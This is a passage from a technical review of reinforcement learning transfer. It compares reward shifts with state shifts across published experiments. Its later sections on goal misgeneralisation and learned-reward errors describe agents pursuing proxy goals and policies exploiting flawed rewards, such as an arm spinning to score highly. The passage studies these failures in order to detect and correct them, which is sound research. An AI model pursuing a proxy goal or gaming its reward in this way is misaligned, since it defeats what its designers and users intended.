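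*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, which Sikchi and colleagues published in April 2025, tunes $z$ in this way. According to the RLDP paper, it improved on zero-shot performance by 10 to 40%. These percentages are relative to the zero-shot score, so a 40% improvement would raise a walker's running score from 334 to about 468, which could still be far below that of a policy trained to run. But any improvement from tuning $z$ shows that the family already contained a better policy than the one selected using the labelled states, so at least that part of the loss came from how $z$ was chosen from the reward labels.

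Retraining the networks can improve a policy further, because it can add skills that no $z$ produced before. *TD-JEPA* continues training with TD3 on the hardest task for each robot, using camera images. The pretrained policies matched the performance of TD3 trained from scratch after much less training, often even with the image-processing layers frozen. The robot collected new experience in the online version of the experiment, while the offline version used only existing recordings labelled with the new reward. The offline version is useful for diagnosis, because if a policy improves on its zero-shot score without new recordings, the existing ones already contained the information it needed, and missing states were not the whole problem.

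Jeen had less success. None of the methods he tested consistently improved on their zero-shot performance after 250,000 steps of online training. In a separate offline test, he pretrained models on 100,000 transitions from random behaviour, then trained them on a much better dataset. After 250,000 learning steps, they did no better than models trained only on the better dataset. The pretraining had apparently not helped, and for now he considers retraining from scratch the better strategy when the pretraining data is this poor.

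## What happens when experiments change the reward and the environment separately and together?

Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) also studied retraining in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*. They changed a robot's reward, then its physics, then both. They wanted to keep the parts of a controller that still work after a change and retrain only the rest.

### Negated rewards and denser bodies

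Their method, Decoupled Dynamics and Reward (DDR), has two modules. The dynamics module learns how the robot's body responds to actions. Its encoder turns the state into a list of 200 numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into a state. A forward model predicts the next list from the current list and the action, while an inverse model infers the action from two successive lists. This module trains on 100,000 samples of random movement, without reward. The reward module contains the policy and an estimate of the policy's return, and takes the encoder's list as input.

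Zhang and colleagues changed the reward by multiplying it by −1, then kept the encoder and trained the reward module on the negated reward. They changed the dynamics by making the body denser and damping the joints more, then retrained the forward and inverse models with the same encoder. Neither model chooses actions, and it is unclear from the paper whether they also retrained the policy. Finally, they made both changes at once. The policy received no description of the change, so it could learn about a new reward only by training on it.

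The experiments compared DDR with A3C, an algorithm that trains one policy from many copies of the robot acting in parallel. One version of A3C started from scratch on the changed task, and another continued from a policy trained on the original task. The table shows the results for Swimmer, a jointed chain that moves through fluid, and Ant, a four-legged robot. Each score is the return under the reward used in that test, so higher is always better. For negated rewards, the paper prints the scores with the opposite sign.

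| Robot and method | Original task | Reward negated | Dynamics changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, DDR | 68 | 86.3 | 66.9 | 65 |
| Swimmer, A3C continued | – | −0.6 | 50.9 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer, A3C from scratch | 55.4 | 4.6 | 48.8 | 4.9 |
| Ant, DDR | 508 | 908 | 793 | 366 |
| Ant, A3C continued | – | 11.8 | 50 | 50.8 |
| Ant, A3C from scratch | 24.3 | −2.2 | 35.2 | 3.5 |

Negating the reward negates a fixed policy's return, so without retraining, the Ant policy that earned 508 would have earned −508 in the reward column. The 908 comes from retraining, so it measures how well a new policy can learn with an old encoder.

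DDR had the highest score in every test, but it already led on Ant by 508 to 24.3 before anything changed. Zhang and colleagues also call A3C brittle. The table is therefore weak evidence that separate modules help with transfer in particular.

Tests that removed parts of DDR help explain why its encoder is useful. On the original Ant task, removing the forward model lowered the score from 508 to 281, and removing the inverse model lowered it to 80.5. An encoder trained only to compress and restore states scored 37.5. The encoder was apparently useful because it learned how actions change the state, which stays the same when only the reward changes.

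Swimmer shows the clearest contrast between the two changes. With continued training, the old A3C policy reached 50.9 after the dynamics change, not far below DDR, but −0.6 after the reward change. A policy trained to swim forwards is a reasonable starting point for a denser body, but it does almost the opposite of what a negated reward requires.

Negating the whole reward also reverses more than the direction of travel. The original reward favors forward speed and each step survived, and penalizes large torques and hard contacts. The negated version rewards backward speed, large torques and hard contacts, and penalizes the robot for surviving. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two tasks are not symmetric for this reason. Some of Ant's score of 908 may come from thrashing its legs.

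This also complicates the last column. Under the original reward, DDR scored higher on Ant with the denser, more damped body than with the normal one (793 against 508), but under the negated reward it scored lower (366 against 908). Damping may limit the violent movements that the negated reward encourages. Without a reference policy trained fully in each condition, the score of 366 could reflect either poor learning or a body that can't score much higher.

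### New speeds and new bodies without retraining

HyperZero uses a network called a hypernetwork to generate a policy network's weights from task parameters. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022) tested it on new target speeds, new body sizes, and both together in *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. The hypernetwork receives the exact speed and size, and the resulting policy runs without any training on the new task.

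The preparation takes a lot of compute. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues first trained a separate TD3 agent for one million steps on every task, then recorded ten episodes from each agent. The hypernetwork learned to produce both policies that copy the recorded actions and estimates of their value.

| Robot | Target speed varied | Body size varied | Both varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | −10 to 10 (40 tasks) | Torso length 0.3 to 0.7 (41 tasks) | 90 tasks |
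| Walker | −5 to 5 (40 tasks) | Torso length 0.1 to 0.5 (41 tasks) | 90 tasks |
| Finger, which spins an object | −15 to 15 (30 tasks) | Finger length 0.1 to 0.4 (31 tasks) | 135 tasks |

A longer torso is also heavier and harder to turn, so a new body size is a dynamics shift. In each condition, the researchers trained on a random 85% of the tasks and tested on the other 15%, and they repeated this with five random seeds.

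HyperZero outperformed the other methods on all three robots in all three conditions. One of these methods used the same training signals but gave the task parameters to a single policy as ordinary inputs, so HyperZero's advantage over it comes from generating separate weights for each task. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues suggest that this lets the network generalise over whole policies instead of single actions.

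The paper shows returns only in plots and gives no figures for the loss in any condition. It concludes that HyperZero reaches "nearly full performance" compared with TD3 agents trained on the test tasks, although its introduction claims this only for "many cases". Some of the TD3 agents were still improving after a million steps, so the true regret may be larger than the comparison suggests. These results don't show whether a new speed, a new body or the combination is hardest.

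The random split also makes the test easier than the phrase "unseen task" implies. The cheetah's 40 target speeds are half a unit apart, apart from a gap at zero, and each split holds out six of them. For a held-out speed in the middle of the list, the chance that both neighbouring speeds are also held out is

$$\frac{5}{39}\times\frac{4}{38} \approx 1.3\%.$$

For a given test speed, training nearly always includes a speed one step away, and about three quarters of the time it includes the speeds on both sides. In 72% of splits, training includes the fastest forward and backward speeds, so every test speed lies between two trained ones. Test combinations of speed and torso length also have close neighbours in training. If the test pairs a speed of 6 with a torso length of 0.5, training usually includes the same speed with a slightly different torso length, and the same torso length with a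 slightly different speed.

Interpolation also keeps the states close to those in the recordings. Recordings of a cheetah running at 5.5 and 6.5 probably contain most of the poses it needs at 6. The speed condition therefore tests quite cleanly whether a policy can follow a slightly different reward description, but it involves little induced state shift. Holding out every speed above 7 would have required the cheetah to take faster strides than any in the recordings.

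The combined condition differs from the separate ones in other ways. It uses only positive speeds, the cheetah's speeds are a whole unit apart, and its torso lengths differ by 0.05 instead of 0.01. Even with exact numbers, a larger loss in this condition could come from the wider spacing of the training tasks.

### Five changes in one grid world

Neither experiment changed where the robot starts, but Wibowo and colleagues included the starting position among the five components they tested in Gridworld, a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent can move one cell in four directions or stay still, and it observes only the cells around it. They trained agents with deep Q-networks (DQN), PPO and A2C, a close relative of A3C, with five runs of each. After episode 250, they changed one component without informing the agent and continued training until episode 400.

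The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the last 50 episodes before the change and the 150 episodes after it.

| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| Start on the right side instead of the bottom | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| New reward values | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Obstacles move one cell per step | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| View shifted by one cell along both axes | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
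| Policy outputs rounded to fixed steps | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |

The shifted view hurt DQN most, while moving obstacles hurt PPO most. A2C had its lowest average with the shifted view, but it partly recovered and ended at 65%, compared with 44% with moving obstacles.

PPO's success rate rose after two of the changes because it was still learning the original task at episode 250. It would have risen further without them, since every method did worse with each change than in its own unchanged runs. For DQN, the averages over all 400 episodes imply a success rate of about 99% after episode 250 if nothing had changed. Compared with that rate, the new starting side lowered DQN's success by about 44 percentage points, and the new rewards lowered it by about 25.

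The new start lowered success rates more than the new rewards did for DQN (41 points against 21) and PPO (14 against 5.5), but less for A2C (9 against 19). Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a state-space shift with a reward shift, but its results don't support a general claim that one is worse.

The reward change was also mild in one respect, because the target stayed where it was. The reward for reaching it and the penalty for hitting an obstacle both fell from 10 to 1, while the penalty for each move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. The move penalty became much larger relative to the target reward, which favours short routes. A frozen policy would have succeeded as often as before, so the drop must have come from continued learning. One possible reason for DQN's drop is that it learns from a memory of past experience, which would have mixed old and new rewards for a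 while.

The first episode after each change roughly shows how the policies performed before they could learn from the change. The reported success rate is an average over 50 episodes, so one new failure can lower it by at most two percentage points. In DQN's first episode from the new side, the average across the five runs fell by exactly two points, so all five must have failed. By the same arithmetic, four of the five runs failed with the shifted view, two with moving obstacles, and none with new rewards or rounded outputs. Five episodes per condition are very few, but the contrast between the new start and the new rewards matches the earlier derivations.

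The algorithms' rankings also depend on the measure. Wibowo and colleagues combine the success rates before and after the change, the final success rate and the speed of recovery into one adaptation score. By this score, DQN did best with moving obstacles and new rewards, A2C with the new start, and PPO with the other two changes. By average success after the change, DQN also did best with rounded outputs, where PPO had the best adaptation score. After the reward change, DQN had the highest success rate, but its success rate had also fallen the most. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

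Gridworld is discrete, which matters most when the starting state changes. An agent that starts on the right side of the grid needs a new route but can use the same five moves, whereas a walker that starts on its back needs new torques and has to control its momentum to get up.

Wibowo and colleagues also reanalyse continuous-control results from Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues released in 2025. A PPO policy for HalfCheetah returned 5,751 without noise, 901 with noisy observations and 3,790 with equally large noise in its actions. A policy trained with the same amount of noise in its reward and tested without it returned 6,812. This doesn't show that policies withstand reward shift, because the noise averaged zero, so it didn't change which policy was best, and the test used the ordinary reward.

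### Tasks outside the training range

Tests in meta-reinforcement learning often leave wider gaps between training and test tasks. These methods train a policy on many tasks so that it can handle a new one after a little experience. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, TAVT, whose policy is given no description of the new task. Instead, the policy explores for two episodes, or four on one of the tasks, and an encoder builds a short task description from the resulting states, actions and rewards. The policy then acts on that description with its weights unchanged. The test is not strictly zero-shot, because the robot receives rewards from the new task before its scored episode.

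TAVT prepares for unfamiliar tasks by mixing the descriptions of training tasks to create virtual tasks. It predicts the rewards and next states for these virtual tasks and trains the policy on the predictions. An older method, LDM, also trains on virtual tasks but predicts only their rewards.

For the cheetah, Kim and colleagues trained on target speeds below 0.5 and between 3 and 3.5, then tested speeds from 0.75 to 2.75. The middle test speed is 1.25 units from the nearest trained one. They left the same gap in the body-mass multipliers for Hopper and Walker2d. On the cheetah's speed tasks and Walker2d's mass tasks, TAVT performed nearly as well as a version that had also trained on the test tasks. LDM failed on the mass tasks because its virtual tasks contained new rewards but no new physics.

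The mass tasks change only the dynamics. According to an appendix, both robots kept their standard reward, although the main text describes the tasks as combining a new reward with new dynamics.

Predicting new physics was also harder for TAVT than predicting new rewards. Errors in the predicted rewards did little harm, but errors in the predicted next states made the method overestimate the value of actions. The best fix was to mix 10% predicted next state with 90% next state recorded in a training task.

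TAVT arranges its task descriptions by a distance between tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$d(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\,|R_i(s,a)-R_j(s,a)| + \eta\, W_2\big(P_i(\cdot\mid s,a),P_j(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

$R$ is the reward, $P$ is the distribution of next states, $W_2$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\eta$ sets the weight on physics. Two tasks that differ only in where the robot starts have a distance of zero. This is reasonable because the same policy is optimal for both, but it means virtual tasks can't prepare the robot for a new start. Virtual tasks attach new rewards and next states to recorded states and actions, so they add little practice in unfamiliar poses.

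Robot-arm tasks from Meta-World show how much the position of the gap matters. The arm has to reach a goal or push an object to it. Kim and colleagues divided the space of possible goals into 125 blocks and called the central 27 the inner region. In one test, the arm trained on outer goals and was tested on inner ones. Another test did the reverse. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the nine methods. MAML learns initial weights that adapt in a few updates, RL² uses a recurrent network's memory, VariBAD estimates which task it is in, and Amago uses a transformer.

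| Method | Reach, same region | Reach, inner | Reach, outer | Push, same region | Push, inner | Push, outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 97 | 56 | 48 | 94 | 78 | 55 |
| RL² | 95 | 86 | 73 | 98 | 79 | 38 |
| VariBAD | 73 | 82 | 82 | 88 | 83 | 65 |
| Amago | 71 | 93 | 43 | 87 | 98 | 83 |
| TAVT | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 92 |

Amago did much better than MAML on inner reaching goals but slightly worse on outer ones. In the usual test, where training and test goals come from the same region, MAML did far better than Amago. That test would have poorly predicted how the two compare on either kind of new goal.

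The outer goals change the reward, but they also require an arm trained on central goals to move its hand, and sometimes an object, to places where it never needed to go in training. The success rates don't show whether RL² dropped from 98% to 38% on pushing because it inferred the wrong goal or because it couldn't push accurately in the new area.

### Does a method's ranking depend on what changed?

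In the Gridworld experiment, the leading method depended on what changed. In the other two experiments, the same method led throughout: DDR had the best score in all six transfer tests, and HyperZero outperformed its competitors in every condition. Each of these two papers introduced the method that won, and DDR already had a large lead on Ant in the original task. The Gridworld experiment compared three established algorithms, none of them designed for these changes.

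Even when the same method leads after both kinds of change, the size of its lead can differ. On Swimmer, DDR was 16 points ahead of the better version of A3C after the dynamics change, but 82 points ahead after the reward change. Other continuous-control results also depend on the kind of change. LDM failed on the mass tasks, Amago failed on outer reaching goals, and some image-based methods swapped rank between new colours and new camera angles. A good result after one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well after another.

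### A new reward from a new starting state

Zhang et al. and Rezaei-Shoshtari et al. both combined a new reward with new dynamics. New dynamics can also lead to unfamiliar poses, but we can't tell from these results how much of a drop in performance came from those poses. The Gridworld experiments changed the starting side and the reward separately, but never together.

Separate tests may not predict the loss when both shifts happen together, as the example of the point on a line shows. The policy here trained only within 1 of zero and always moves the point by 0.618 outside that range. The table gives its regret when the effort weight rises from 1 to 10, when the point starts at 10 instead of 1, and when both happen.

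| Starting position | Effort weight 1 | Effort weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 435 | 280 |

The combined regret is 280, less than the sum of the two separate losses, which is about 437. When the state is far from zero, the policy moves too little. The best first move from 10 is 6.18 under the original reward but only 2.70 when effort is penalized more heavily, so the policy's small steps are less of a mistake. With another reward, the combined regret could just as well exceed the sum.

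A limited search found no continuous-control studies from 2025 or 2026 that vary the reward and the starting state both separately and together, though one may exist. The usual classification, which has no category for a new starting state, may be part of the reason. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, for example, divides its subject into task generalisation, where only the reward function changes, and dynamics generalisation, where only the physics changes.

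Recent experiments follow the same division. *SUAF* (2026), which proposes another way to learn reusable features, holds out some reward tasks for walking, navigation and manipulation while keeping the dynamics fixed. *Robust Successor Features* crosses two factors, but they are reward and dynamics, and the setting is a two-dimensional grid. Its full model trained on all four combinations of two reward settings and two transition probabilities, then received the exact parameters of each test environment. The average error of its value estimates was 0.063, lower than for versions trained with variation in only the reward or only the dynamics.

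## Can unfamiliar states make a policy pursue the wrong goal?

In most of the failures described so far, the policy did its task badly in unfamiliar states. A policy can also keep its skills in such states but use them to get to the wrong place. The reward rule is the same as in training, but the robot behaves as if it had been trained on a different reward, so an observer could easily mistake the failure for a reward shift.

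*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised still acts capably, but in a way that fits some other reward $R'$, so it earns little of the intended reward $R$.

Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent chooses from a fixed list of moves, so this isn't continuous control. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the right end had always coincided in training, so both goals had earned the same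 reward.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins placed anywhere in the test levels.

Moving the coin is a state-space shift, because touching it still earns the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for this kind of failure. Training has to be varied enough for the skill to carry over to new states, and some other goal has to coincide with the intended one in training but not in the test. They consider both easy to meet in realistic problems.

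### A hand on a rail

The same thing can happen to a reaching arm. Suppose its hand slides along a straight rail from −1 to 1. The hand starts at 0, moves up to 0.1 per step, and after each move receives a reward of minus its distance from a button. An episode lasts 50 steps, without discounting. In training, the button is always at the right end. A policy that moves to the button and a policy that always moves right both reach it in ten steps and earn a return of −4.5.

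The table shows what happens when the button is at the left end instead. It includes a third policy, which stops working in the new situation and leaves the hand at 0.

| Policy | Return | Final distance to button | Final distance to right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to the button | −4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Always moves right | −95.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Doesn't move | −50 | 1 | 1 |

The return shows that two of the policies fail, but not why. It is also a poor measure of how much skill remains, because the policy that always moves right scores worse than the one that does nothing. The distance to the button has the same weakness. Only the distance to the right end shows that the second policy went quickly and exactly to where the button used to be. An experimenter can calculate all three measures from the recorded positions, but must first think of the right end as a possible goal.

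Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply the same idea to returns. They score test episodes under both the intended reward and a suspected substitute, which they call the proxy. On the rail, the policy that always moves right would have a proxy return of −4.5, the best possible.

Even this doesn't show whether the policy learned "move right" or "go to position 1". Extending the rail to position 2 would distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in CoinRun by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the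 same training.

### Robot arms that return to the old place

The closest demonstration in continuous control comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object on the table, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs closed it almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training, although a different object was now there. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did the same but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes.

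This could mean that the arm always goes to the same place in a familiar scene, or that the object's name makes it go to where that object was during training. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and requested a different object. Three models still went to the location from the scene's original task. The other three, including $\pi_{0.5}$ in most episodes, went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes. The first test was a state-space shift, but explaining its result required this second test, which changes the reward because the instruction defines the arm's goal.

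*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a cruder error. When the requested object was missing and a different one lay on the table, VLAs almost unconditionally picked up the different one, and they grasped it competently.

These models learned by copying demonstrations, not from reward. A limited search found no equally clear case in a continuous-control policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the rail example gives no reason to think such policies can't fail in the same way.

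Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside $\pi_{0.5}$. The instruction can influence the arm through the image, where the network matches the object's name to a location, or directly, through connections to the part that generates movements. They blocked each route in turn. For this test, they did not count cases where the moved object happened to be in another task's usual place, so the unmodified model scored 29 out of 200. Blocking the image route reduced the score to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so a test in familiar scenes would not have shown that this route could cause problems.

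They turned this into a correction that needs no retraining. At each step of generating a movement, the correction estimates how much each route contributes by blocking it and measuring the change. It then amplifies the image route's contribution and subtracts the direct route's. In one set of tests with moved objects, this raised the share of episodes in which $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the correction's strength using some of the same starting states as in the final tests. Because the weights never changed, the model must already have had much of the skill it needed.

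Distance also mattered in another set of tests, where the unmodified model reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. The correction raised the success rate in the second group to 50%. That rate rose to 81% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the image route's contribution with a push in the true direction of the target.

### Training on cases that separate the goals

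One remedy for the hand on the rail is to put the button on the left in some training episodes. If a share $\alpha$ of episodes has it there, always moving right lowers the average return by $91\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 1%, this loss is 0.91, a fifth of the usual total penalty of 4.5. When $\alpha$ is 0.1%, the loss is 0.09, and training may stop before it removes such a small loss.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version for returns scaled between 0 and 1 and training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training environments separate the proxy from the intended goal, training can produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every environment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because it doesn't model which policies a network tends to learn.

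They propose minimising worst-case regret instead of maximising average return. During training, an adversary picks the environments where the current policy's regret is highest. On the rail, it would keep putting the button on the left until the policy stopped losing 91 there. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of the available environments. This bound assumes that the policy can observe which environment it is in, that training can produce the revealing environments, and that the reward in them is correct.

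Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-world mazes. In two of them, policies from ordinary training on randomly drawn levels misgeneralised until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. Methods that train more often on levels with a high estimated regret usually needed fewer such levels. One of these methods could start with none if it was allowed to edit levels so that they separated the goals.

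However, the estimate of regret can be wrong. In a maze where the agent collected keys to open chests, the more flexible of the two adversaries did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved so far, which was inaccurate in levels where chests were rare. When it used the exact best return instead, it prevented the failure at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested.

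These experiments used discrete moves, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well for a robot arm. In an earlier approach, from *CoinRun* (2023), an agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward there. That approach requires access to the new situations.

### Learned rewards can be wrong in new states

So far the reward has been correct, and only the policy has generalised badly. When engineers can't write down a reward, they often train a network to estimate one from human judgements, and this network can also fail in unfamiliar states. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this failure in three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch.

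They compared 52,326 pairs of trajectories, using a known true reward to decide which trajectory in each pair was better. They trained a reward network to predict these preferences, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
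| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let $x$ be the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, with the mouth at 0 and the space in front of the face negative. A correct reward is $-|x|$, which equals $x$ in front of the face, so a network can fit the data equally well with $x$. The two rewards differ behind the head, where $x$ is positive, and a policy trained on $x$ moves the spoon past the mouth. The reward learned in the experiment had much the same error.

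This wasn't visible in the table's high accuracy because the new comparisons came from the same kind of trajectory as the old ones. The policy then left that range because the learned reward was higher outside it. In the reaching task, it folded the arm and spun it very fast. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. Under the true reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6 respectively. Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. Removing joint angles and velocities, which didn't directly affect the true reward in this task, greatly improved the resulting policy.

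We can distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the failed episodes with the training reward. The spinning arm scores very well, so the reward was wrong, while the hand that moves away from the button scores badly, so the policy was wrong. Tien and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the learned reward is perfect.

### Reusing a learned reward with new objects

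*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes two ways a learned reward can fail when the scene changes. In reward misspecification, the reward fits the demonstrations but misses their purpose. For example, a robot that sees people keep coffee away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, when the point was to keep liquids away from electronics. In out-of-distribution misgeneralisation, the reward is right for the training scenes but gives arbitrary values when a new object appears. For example, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush may give a meaningless score for packing modelling clay, even though both are art supplies.

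GIFT leaves the learned reward unchanged and alters what it receives. A language model first compares the user's demonstrations with other trajectories in the same scenes and writes a short description of the user's intent, such as "pack art supplies". In a new scene, the language model decides whether each object matters for that intent. If so, GIFT relabels it as the corresponding training object, and otherwise as a distractor. With $f_{\hat\omega}$ for the relabelling under the inferred intent $\hat\omega$, the score of a new trajectory $\xi'$ is

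$$\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\big).$$

So the clay gets the score the paintbrush would have had in its place. Matching objects by appearance or name would not give this result. A broomstick was similar to a paintbrush in image features, and a toothbrush was similar to it in language features.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks, using different objects for training and testing from a pool of more than 50. They measured how often the reward ranked the trajectory a user would prefer above the other in a pair. Compared with the next-best method in each case, GIFT improved this by 20% for packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and by 7% for carrying a mug or sweeping up a spill. The alternatives included the same language model without the inferred intent. In two tasks on a real Franka arm, GIFT also gave higher scores to trajectories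 that handled the right objects.

These tests show that the reward ranks trajectories better, but not that a policy trained on it would avoid the kind of exploitation Tien and colleagues found. GIFT changes object labels and leaves positions alone, so it would not fix the case where the spoon goes behind the head. Amin and colleagues also report that the language model's descriptions vary in how general they are, and that GIFT has no step for checking uncertain cases with the user. If the inferred intent is too broad or too narrow, the relabelling can produce the wrong reward. The experiments supplied object descriptions directly, so the results don't reflect errors in recognising objects.

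### Changes that matter to one user and not to another

In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of cases. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things. The training reward doesn't show which, because the agent never had to choose between shape and colour during training.

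Peng and colleagues designed their study around this ambiguity and tested five kinds of change. In the first two, the robot's goal or another task object looked different, in a way that either mattered to the user or didn't. In the next two, a new object appeared, with or without consequences for the task. The fifth covered all other changes, such as a goal in a new place. They ran the tests in a two-dimensional navigation task with continuous moves, a grid world called Minigrid, and VIMA, where a robot arm picks up objects and puts them down.

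Suppose the navigation policy fails when its goal turns yellow. The user demonstrates the right behaviour once. An algorithm then searches for the smallest edit to the scene that would make the policy's actions match the demonstration, such as turning the goal red again. This edited scene, called a counterfactual, shows that the policy can still reach a goal in that position and that the colour caused the failure. The user then says whether the colour should matter. If not, the algorithm recolours the demonstration in every other available colour and retrains the policy on all the versions. The user has to be asked because this retraining would teach the robot the wrong behaviour if the user wanted it to go only to yellow goals.

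In a pilot study without counterfactuals, none of the five participants identified the relevant features better than chance. Some listed too many because they didn't know what might affect the policy, and others missed features that did not vary in what they saw. In the main study, 20 participants completed 12 tasks each, for a total of 240 responses. Those who received counterfactuals identified the cause of the failure significantly more often in all three settings, and the more accurate answers led to more efficient retraining. When the changed feature did matter to the assigned goal, participants correctly rejected the proposed counterfactual 79% of the time.

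The counterfactuals in this study came from ideal demonstrations, and the algorithm tried every edit on a complete list of possible ones. A cluttered kitchen would have far too many possible edits to search this way. The paper doesn't make clear whether the same people answered before and after they saw the counterfactual, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the task a second time.

The users' answers also determine whether the failure was due to state-space shift or reward shift. If goals of any color count, a robot that stops when it sees a yellow goal has failed in an unfamiliar state, but if only yellow goals count, the user has introduced a reward shift.

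### Is it really pursuing a goal?

Saying that a policy has a goal may overstate what its network represents. The policy on the rail, for example, could be a network that outputs 0.1 for every input. Such a network doesn't need to represent the right end of the rail, and "it extrapolates a constant" describes it as well as "it wants to go right".

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that was trained with its goal always in the top right corner of a grid and gets stuck when the goal or the obstacles move. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it is closer to a capability failure, because the agent does not competently pursue the wrong goal.

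Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. It compares how probable the observed movements would be if the policy were pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable they would be if it were an arbitrary rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The result depends on which goals and rules the experimenter considers likely beforehand. If "always output 0.1" is a likely rule, the hand on the rail no longer counts as evidence of a goal. They also say that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

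Consistent choices are another kind of evidence. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then placed them in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them new. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give each object a single score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target. Training did not require this consistency, and erratic extrapolation would not produce it. But a network that responds more strongly to some shapes and colours would also rank objects consistently, so the result doesn't show that the agents represent goals internally.

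The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ don't fit either description neatly. One route through the network moves the arm toward the object, and the other moves it toward the object's old location. Which route has the stronger effect varies from episode to episode, so calling either location the policy's goal would ignore the effect of the other route.

An experimenter could get a clearer answer for a reaching arm from more demanding tests, such as putting an obstacle between the hand and the right end or pushing the hand off course halfway. A network that only repeats a familiar movement will press against the obstacle or end up in the wrong place. If the hand goes around the obstacle and still reaches the right end from many starting positions, the hypothesis that the network pursues the right end predicts its behaviour better than any list of memorised movements.

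## How should a test be built to tell the two failures apart?

A crossed test runs one trained policy with the old reward and a new one, from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, in all four combinations, while keeping the physics and the observations the same. An obstacle or a push can show whether a reaching arm is heading for a particular place, but only if the experimenter already suspects that place, whereas the crossed test doesn't require such a guess.

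### Four cells and a common scale

For example, a walker might train at target speeds of 1 to 1.6 and 2.4 to 3 metres per second, always starting from standing, with the target speed as an input to its policy. The old reward is for walking at 1.5 metres per second, and the new reward is for walking at 2. The new speed is at least 0.4 metres per second from every training target, whereas the held-out speeds in the HyperZero tests nearly always had a trained speed one step away. The familiar start is standing, and the unfamiliar start is lying on its back.

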